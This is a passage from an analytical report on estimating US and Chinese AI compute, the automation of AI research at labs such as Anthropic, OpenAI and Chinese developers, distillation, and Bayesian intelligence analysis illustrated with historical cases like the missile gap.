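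A site's electrical capacity limits what it can run, but does not show how many racks are full, and the power station may be far away. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that a new substation at Colossus could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly the size of an existing one. The local utility's announcements supported this estimate. Analysts studying Chinese sites would often have no such announcements to check against.

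Companies sometimes disclose the number of chips directly, as the developer Crusoe did for Abilene in its 2024 impact report. Their statements about future sites are weaker evidence. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a reported order for a one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of computers would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents. The order suggests what DeepSeek intends, but Huawei still has to make the chips.

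Even with a perfect estimate of a site's computing power, an outsider may not know who uses it. Google owns the chips at the Omaha site, but Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset for the compute leading developers use, because ownership is a poor guide to it.

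### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. Under the export controls described in Epoch's smuggling report, Chinese customers can generally rent chips abroad legally, with restrictions on particular users and purposes. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

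Neither Chinese customs records nor images of Chinese territory would reveal AI work that Chinese companies do on chips rented abroad. About 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are commercially available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, but the share used by Chinese customers is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers, since the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses such compute. Rented chips would be less dependable in a confrontation, because Washington could order American companies to cut off access.

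### Estimates of national compute

Together, these sources give rough estimates of Chinese and US computing power at the end of 2025. In Epoch's smuggling report, the 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings China's total to about 1.9 million. Applying the 72% share from customs records to sales of 20 million gives about 14 million for the United States.

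| Compute at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| China, legal imports and domestic chips | about 1.2 million | not estimated |
| China, smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| China, total inside the country | about 1.9 million | about 1.5 to 2.8 million, counting only the uncertainty about smuggling |
| United States, total inside the country | about 14 million | not estimated |

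On these figures, the United States has five to ten times as much compute as China, most likely about seven times. The real uncertainty is larger because the range leaves out errors in the other rows.

ChinaTalk's total for China is higher, at about 2.7 million, partly because it includes access to Western cloud services. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known work and arrived at 2.8 million. This supports the first estimate only modestly, because the second analyst considers the method less precise and published the result a day after the first.

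China lags the United States much more in chip production than in its stock of chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. China has narrowed the gap by acquiring foreign chips, so a forecast of its compute depends heavily on export policy and smuggling. If China received the full million H200s, each equivalent to about one H100, its stock would grow by about half.

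That range is wide, from 21 to 49, because the result depends on which number format is used to measure Nvidia's newest chips. H100-equivalents have a similar weakness because they compare the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do, while running an AI system also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew 2.6 times. The first figure may matter more for a workforce of automated researchers.

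### Beijing's view of the United States

Chinese analysts have an easier task than American analysts in some respects. American companies publish accounts, local governments put permits online, and Elon Musk has announced details of xAI's data centres on social media. Chinese analysts can also consult Epoch's database as easily as Americans can. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared the two countries but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and they left China out of their chart of planned sites because they had too little information.

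American companies design many of the chips China uses and have records of their legal sales, which gives Washington one advantage. Beijing has a harder time learning what American chips are used for. It can see a new data centre in Texas years before it opens without knowing whether the chips will be used to serve customers or to do AI research. The sites also change quickly, and the computing capacity of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

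### From chips to research capacity

Suppose an analyst counts one million H100-equivalents in a rival country. The true number could be up to 30% lower or 40% higher, which is between 700,000 and 1.4 million. The analyst also thinks 25% to 75% of the chips are used for AI research and the rest serve customers.

- Low estimate: 700,000 × 25% = 175,000 chips for research
- High estimate: 1.4 million × 75% = 1.05 million chips for research

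The high estimate is six times the low one because the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of two and their use by a factor of three. Even a perfect count would leave a threefold range. The example is not extreme, since the estimates of China's stock above differ by a factor of almost two.

The extremes occur only if both estimates are too high or both are too low. If the errors are independent, and each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% interval spans a factor of about 3.7. But the errors may be correlated, because a government that hides chips is more likely to want them for research than for customer service.

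An intelligence explosion would probably begin within one programme, so the analyst also needs to know how the country divides its research chips. If the leading developer has 10% to 30% of them, it has between 17,500 and 315,000 chips, an eighteenfold range. The upper figure would be too low if the government pooled several companies' chips.

### Monitoring by intelligence agencies

In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute that do not depend on the other country's consent. Inspectors admitted under an agreement could check the data centres that a country declared, but each side would also need confidence that the other had no large undeclared ones. Governments might also want an agreement before the technology for inspecting chips is ready, and the agencies would then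 have to do much of the checking.

The Institute wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it. It suggests using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. It compares this to how American intelligence supports international inspectors by tracking the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Chips are harder to track in one respect because, unlike plutonium, they can be used from another country over a network.

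Images and supply records mainly help locate and count chips, and private researchers can already estimate the number to within a factor of about two. Secret sources could add most by revealing how the chips are used. An informant who knew how a laboratory divided its chips between research and serving customers might narrow the estimate more than another year of satellite images.

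## How far have American and Chinese developers automated their own research?

American developers now publish some of what a secret source could reveal about a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI released figures on automated research in September 2026, and in November METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal data. There is much less public evidence about Chinese developers, and most of it comes from the developers' own claims.

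### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

The 26% figure for August 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a prototype index of automation. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction at AL3, and completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises at AL4. Anthropic counts its AI system Claude as "leading" the work at AL4. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

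Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and rated them with its own models. The index measures AI's share of the work, not how fast the work gets done, and the jump from 1% to 26% could exaggerate how much that share changed. AI may already have been doing most of a task that moves from AL3 to AL4, and the difference may be that a person now checks it less often.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold. Tom's Hardware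 reports that Anthropic itself concedes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks, such as making the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the average speed-up on this task rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The task suits AI unusually well because speed is easy to measure. Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. In another Anthropic study, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company had picked 129 moments at which the human's choice left room for improvement.

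PostTrainBench, which Clark also describes, is closer to the work of building a model. An AI agent tries to improve a small open model's scores through further training, and the result is compared with the version that the model's developer released. In April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the developers' human teams.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can handle well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, it had used fewer days of agent work than of human work.

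An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, so the ratio does not measure how much research the agents did. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had more chips.

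OpenAI's most informative figure may be the minimal share of its coding agents' text that is high-level planning. People still decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's data therefore give little sign that AI has begun to do what CSET ranks as the hardest part of research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's published risk reports have been a poor guide to the pace of its research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. The staff survey behind the report was small and coarsely worded, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

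Anthropic's next report, in August, acknowledged a significant speed-up, but the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This was the best evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but METR soon challenged it. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

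METR's central estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

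METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The August report and METR's assessment contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done at the time without AI. METR compared the recent growth of benchmark scores with their growth in an earlier period. That earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest.

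In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation came from an earlier staff survey, so it has the same weakness.

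Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

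A doubled pace does not show that Anthropic has a self-sustaining loop, because a one-time boost from better tools would look the same for a while. Researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

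Still, the finding makes Cunningham and colleagues' mid-2026 calculation a weaker reason for complacency. Several informed observers had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI commentator thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Chinese systems that help build their successors

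In February 2026, the Shanghai company MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, which is code that engineers have saved to a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, which has been added to the main version of a program, in May 2026. MiniMax reported about the same figure for three months earlier, but few people would conclude that it was ahead of Anthropic in automating research. Even a fairly weak model can write most of a developer's code if engineers spend a lot of time correcting the results.

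Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives a second example from the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025, the institute described a system that records how AI agents use tools and trains the model on those records. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures, or basic designs, in two days.

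If the claim is accurate, the system can propose and test designs without a person choosing each one, but those designs may not improve a large model. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a design that works in a quick test may be of little use to a frontier developer. American evidence has the same weakness, since Anthropic's code-speed test also uses a small model.

Qian thinks MiniMax and the Shanghai institute are both attempting recursive self-improvement in most technical senses of the term, though neither used it or its Chinese equivalent. MiniMax said it was near "infinite agent scaling", and the institute presented its work as a contribution to the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. Z.ai and Moonshot AI are also investing heavily in coding agents. Qian doubts that these developers are hiding anything, since automating coding is useful to any software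 company, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

This evidence makes it likely that leading Chinese developers have automated a substantial part of their coding, but it doesn't show much about how far they have automated experiments or the choice of research directions. An American analyst would want Chinese equivalents of OpenAI's figures on human intervention and METR's comparison of employees' estimates with measured progress.

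### Is Beijing pursuing an intelligence explosion?

Chinese policy documents often mention 通用人工智能, which can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Much of the dispute over Beijing's aims depends on which translation is right.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that China's leaders have moved steadily toward AGI since 2017. He finds the goal of "generalizable" intelligence already in that year's national AI plan. Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths" toward AGI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan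 to spread AI through science, industry and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson argues that Beijing can pursue both advanced research and industrial use. He says wide deployment brings economic growth and political legitimacy, while research breakthroughs make China less dependent on foreign technology. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has publicly described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

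Johnson's evidence from institutes and money is stronger than his inferences about goals. He acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI. Qian thinks that in 2017 the Chinese phrase could safely be read as general-purpose AI, which would remove the starting point of Johnson's history. Johnson himself describes the August 2025 plan as largely about using AI agents and models across the economy.

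Qian sees a change in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan calls for exploring paths to AGI and separately for developing general-purpose large models, so the two terms can no longer mean the same thing. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and "explore" is a weak commitment. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, considers spreading AI to everyone more important than pursuing AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, likewise sees China's priority as solving practical development problems. Official support for robots may have more to do with a shrinking workforce than with any theory of intelligence.

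Many Chinese scientists who want AGI expect it to come from AI that interacts with the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a system that acts through a body, observes the results and uses them to retrain itself. Wu Yongming argues that self-improvement cannot rely on a fixed stock of human data. A self-improvement loop that depends on robots would probably run more slowly than one made only of software, because robots collect experience in real time. But DeepSeek has shown little interest in robots, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who considers robots crucial, still expects large models to remain the foundation.

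Qian suggests that the chip shortage has encouraged this outlook because China's factories would be an advantage on this route to AGI. Her explanation also applies to the United States, where developers have many chips but fewer factories and favour a theory in which software and computing power decide the outcome. Each country may therefore overlook the other's progress while looking for the kind it is making itself.

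The scientists have some access to China's leaders. Professor Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo session that Xi chaired in April 2025. He defines AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world. At a major AI conference three months after the briefing, he described systems that pursue a goal and use the results to refine their own behaviour.

Qian's reading fits the public record better than a claim that Beijing already has a programme to start an intelligence explosion. Even Johnson's documents concern general AI and do not describe AI taking over AI research. But Beijing's present aims are a weak basis for predicting Chinese capability. Chinese companies are automating their coding for commercial reasons, and the government could build on that work if it changed its mind.

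### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap usually compare released models. Epoch AI finds that open models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. This comparison matters because many leading Chinese developers release their models openly. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

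In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model it tested solved over 20% more tasks. Software engineering is also the part of AI research that developers have automated most. The evaluation is more than a year old, and the department administers chip export controls, so it has some stake in the findings.

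All these tests miss models that developers keep to themselves. METR learned that Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October 2026. Including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to 1.9 times, from an earlier 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A Chinese analyst without a source inside Anthropic would have had little reason to doubt that view.

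The gap between American and Chinese developers' internal models can be wider or narrower than the gap between their released models. Suppose American developers use a new model for three months before releasing it, while Chinese developers wait one month. A four-month gap between released models would then be a six-month gap between internal ones. If Chinese developers waited five months instead, the internal gap would be two months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long developers in either country wait.

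A lag measured in months is also slow to show a change of pace. If the leader doubles its speed while a follower four months behind keeps its old pace, the measured lag stays at four months for the next four months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up. The lag then grows by half a month every month, reaching eight months a year after the acceleration. Delayed releases would hide the change for longer. A stable lag in late 2026 is therefore compatible with American developers having already begun to pull away.

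If the lag stayed at four months for another year despite faster American progress, that would suggest Chinese developers had sped up too. They might have automated more of their own research or copied the leaders more quickly, but one could not tell which from the lag alone.

Even a perfect comparison of models would leave each developer's capacity for recursive self-improvement uncertain. To automate research, a developer also has to connect a model to its code, data and experiments, and its researchers have to trust the results enough to use them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking other quantities, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

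A developer also needs enough chips to run the model at scale. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. The higher figure is equivalent to $1.75 million per person over 250 working days. A Chinese developer with an equally good model but far fewer chips could not give many researchers that much help, although it might serve fewer customers and use the chips for research instead.

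A restriction on one model can also mislead an observer. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. An outsider who learned only that Astra work had slowed would have greatly overestimated the effect on OpenAI's research.

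### Do Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which may include worked solutions or code. Companies routinely do this with their own models. American developers object when competitors distill their models in violation of the terms of service.

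OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

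Those figures come from a company that has access to its own account records but also has a commercial interest in the matter and publicly supports chip restrictions. They are evidence of large-scale collection, but do not show how much the data improved any Chinese model or what the developers could have achieved with data they made themselves.

DeepSeek's researchers have denied the charge as it applies to R1, the model that made the company famous. In correspondence published with their September 2025 *Nature* paper, they said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other AI systems. They trained R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct solutions. Other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested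 that it works without a stronger model to copy.

Some Chinese developers have probably used the outputs of American models extensively, but distillation is unlikely to explain all of China's progress. MiniMax is the largest alleged user of Claude's outputs and also claims that AI writes 80% of its code, so part of its automation may depend on abilities that its models learned from Claude.

An estimate of what China could do alone depends more on how much of its developers' progress comes from American outputs than on the present gap. Losing access would roughly halve the pace of a developer that gets half of each year's improvement from those outputs, unless it found a substitute, but would hardly slow one that gets a tenth. Gan's figure of 81% for the share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion covers every route by which a leader's work can help, so a count of exchanges with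 Claude can't confirm or refute it.

Distillation also works only on models a developer can query, so Chinese developers can't use it to learn directly from unreleased American models. During a pause, however, they can still learn from American models that remain on sale, and doing so may take less computing power than the original developer needed to create the ability.

Developers can learn a rival's ideas without access to its models' outputs. McCandlish withheld the causes of Anthropic's speed-up because other developers could use them, but those developers could also learn them from a published method or a departing employee. Blocking suspicious accounts would not prevent that, though it would provide a useful test. If a Chinese developer lost access to American models and its next models improved as quickly as before, American analysts would have good reason to raise their estimate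 of what it could do alone.

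## How can the evidence be combined, and how wrong have such estimates been?

How far analysts should raise an estimate after a result like that depends on how likely the result would have been if their old estimate were right. They can calculate the change exactly with Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability. For a rival's AI programme, most of the numbers that go into the calculation are guesses, but it shows which guesses matter most.

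### A worked example

Suppose American analysts want to know whether China has a covert recursive programme, a secret project in which AI does most of the research that produces better AI. Chinese analysts could ask the same about the United States. Before looking at new evidence, the American analysts put the probability, called the prior, at 10%. They then learn that several leading researchers have stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site. They think there is a 60% chance of seeing this if the programme exists and a 10% chance if it does not, since the researchers might have joined an ordinary military project.

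In 1,000 such cases, the programme would exist in 100, and the signal would appear in 60 of those. It would also appear in 90 of the 900 cases without a programme, so 60 of the 150 signals, or 40%, would point to a real programme. If the analysts looked for the signal and did not find it, the probability would fall to about 5%, because the programme would exist in 40 of the remaining 850 cases.

The calculation is quicker in odds. A 10% prior is odds of 1 to 9. The signal is six times as likely with a programme as without one, so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or 40%. A second independent signal of the same strength raises them to 36 to 9, or 80%, and a third to 216 to 9, or 96%.

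Signals are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the programme exists, seeing one does not change the chance of seeing the others. Three reports from one informant are not independent. If he invented the first, he probably invented the rest, so the probability stays at 40%. American agencies made the mistake of treating such reports as independent before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They had about a hundred reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up.

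Shared assumptions, like a shared source, can make estimates less independent of each other, as they do in the public estimates of smuggled chips. A satellite image, a gap in customs records and an intercepted message would be closer to independent.

The result also depends on the prior:

| Prior | After one signal | After three independent signals | After looking and finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
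| 1% | 6% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 96% | 5% |
| 30% | 72% | 99% | 16% |

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so we cannot use past frequencies to tell which row is right. Enough independent evidence would bring the three analysts' estimates closer together, as the third column shows, but only if they agree on how likely each signal is under each hypothesis. The participants in CSET's workshop did not agree on this.

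### Comparing explanations

A real analyst has more than two hypotheses to consider. Researchers who stop publishing might be working on a covert recursive programme, a weapon, or a commercial product that their employer wants to protect. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, advised analysts to list every plausible explanation before looking for evidence against each one. Otherwise they tend to collect facts that fit their favourite explanation without noticing that the same facts fit the others.

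AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If the analysts would expect such purchases 90% of the time with a covert programme and 60% of the time without one, the purchases raise a 10% prior probability of a covert programme to only 14%, however large they are.

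Silence can be more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Silence from an AI laboratory is weaker evidence because companies also keep research secret to protect their profits.

Once analysts have a probability, they have to express it so that policymakers will understand it. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s, asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. A directive for American intelligence agencies now defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" as 95% to 99%. In the worked example, the analysts would call the programme "unlikely" after one signal, though its probability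 had quadrupled.

The directive treats confidence separately, basing it on the quality of the sources and reasoning. The analysts might arrive at 40% but have low confidence in it because they guessed the 60% and the 10%. A bill before the Senate would write the directive's standards into law, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

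### What distorts the estimate

**Concealment** makes a real programme less likely to produce a signal. If secrecy cuts the chance of seeing one from 60% to 20%, finding nothing lowers the 10% prior only to 9%. An analyst unaware of the secrecy would lower it to 5% and feel reassured without good reason.

Poor collection has the same effect. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former case officer Mulligan (2026) warns that officers who recruit foreign sources may not recognise valuable information about AI when they hear it. Headquarters can send them a list of questions, but they will probably not report anything the list doesn't cover. Mulligan recommends basic training in AI for all case officers.

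**Bluff** makes the signal more likely when there is no programme. If the chance of a false signal rises from 10% to 40%, seeing the signal raises the probability of a programme only to 14%. False information can also understate progress, and according to AI Frontiers, a state that fears sabotage is likely to spread it. Informants may also lie for money. Mulligan points out that a fabricator can now use a language model to produce a plausible backstory and unlimited reports, with fake documents and photographs to support them.

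**Mirror-imaging** is the assumption that a rival thinks as we do. American analysts might look in Chinese documents for a plan to build superintelligence, find little, and conclude that China is not trying to automate AI research. But Chinese developers have begun to discuss self-improvement openly. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but mostly do not think in terms of superintelligence. They could therefore build much of the feedback loop without the goal of superintelligence that American analysts expect to find.

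The opposite error is to assume that China must be pursuing the same kind of AI progress as the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Beijing's analysts can make similar mistakes. For example, an official used to a state that directs its companies may read an American laboratory's call for a slowdown as government policy.

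**Agencies' interests** can push an estimate either way. In 1981 the KGB began telling its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. A government that gives its agencies a list of signs of an approaching intelligence explosion could have the same problem.

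Pressure can also come from outside the agencies. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that American agencies underestimate their adversaries, especially China's strategy toward Taiwan and the danger of cyber attacks. An agency that misses a threat gets more criticism than one that raises a false alarm, because after a false alarm the government can claim that its response prevented the danger. But officials who want a trade deal or a summit may prefer a calm estimate.

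**Slow reporting** is a particular problem with AI. The American agencies' latest annual assessment uses information available as of 14 March 2026. If a Chinese laboratory changed as fast as Anthropic did between February and August, even an accurate description of it in March would have been badly out of date by the end of summer.

An old estimate needs correcting even without new evidence. Suppose the 10% prior was right when the analysts wrote it, and there is a 3% chance each month that China starts a covert programme if it does not already have one. A year later, the right figure would be about 38%, so analysts who still used 10% would be nearly four times too low.

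### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. The German army had started a uranium research programme in 1939. In terms of the worked example, the prior was high and the Allies had little information to lower it.

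In 1942, however, the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. Germany never had a working reactor. British intelligence was fairly confident by early 1944 that there was no large German effort, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, would not rely on that. He thought the lack of evidence could also mean good concealment. In November 1944 an American mission following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed how little progress Germany had made.

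The fear of a German bomb helped start the American bomb project. It also led the Allies to sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water from Norway, including by sinking a ferry, which killed 18 people. The project did not slow down when the fear proved unfounded. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it because Germany had no bomb. The United States used the weapon against Japan in August 1945.

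German nuclear scientists had also misjudged their rivals, assuming that their own research was ahead. After Germany surrendered, Britain held ten of them in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, show that many of the ten at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range bombers over an air show near Moscow. Western observers counted 28, but the usual account is that there were only 18, because ten flew past, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more. American analysts combined such sightings with estimates of how many bombers Soviet factories could build. By 1956 they were forecasting as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956, and the photographs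 showed far fewer bombers than expected.

The fear then moved to missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Declassified American estimates show how the forecasts compared with what the Soviet Union built:

| Date of estimate | American estimate | Actual Soviet number |
|---|---|---|
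| 1956 | up to 800 heavy bombers by about 1960 | fewer than 200 |
| August 1958 | 500 intercontinental missiles possible by 1961 or 1962 | a few dozen by late 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 | about 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place | about 4 |

Most of the error came from assuming that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. Khrushchev had decided to build few of the first missiles, which were clumsy and expensive, and to wait for better ones. An analyst who counts a rival's chips and assumes that they are all used for AI research would make the same mistake.

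The agencies' estimates also matched their interests. In June 1961 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, put the Soviet force at about 120 launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought there were only a few. Satellite photographs showed within months that the Army and Navy were right, though their interest in a low number does not mean that they reached it dishonestly.

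By then the error had affected policy. Congress had added almost $1 billion to the Air Force's budget in 1956, mostly for bombers. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he continued a build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think that American superiority, which the government made public in October 1961, was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade. After being embarrassed by their earlier overestimates, American analysts underestimated the Soviet build-up for much of that period.

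### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The most relevant case for a pause is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke an agreement without rivals learning how large it was. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards began to expand the programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

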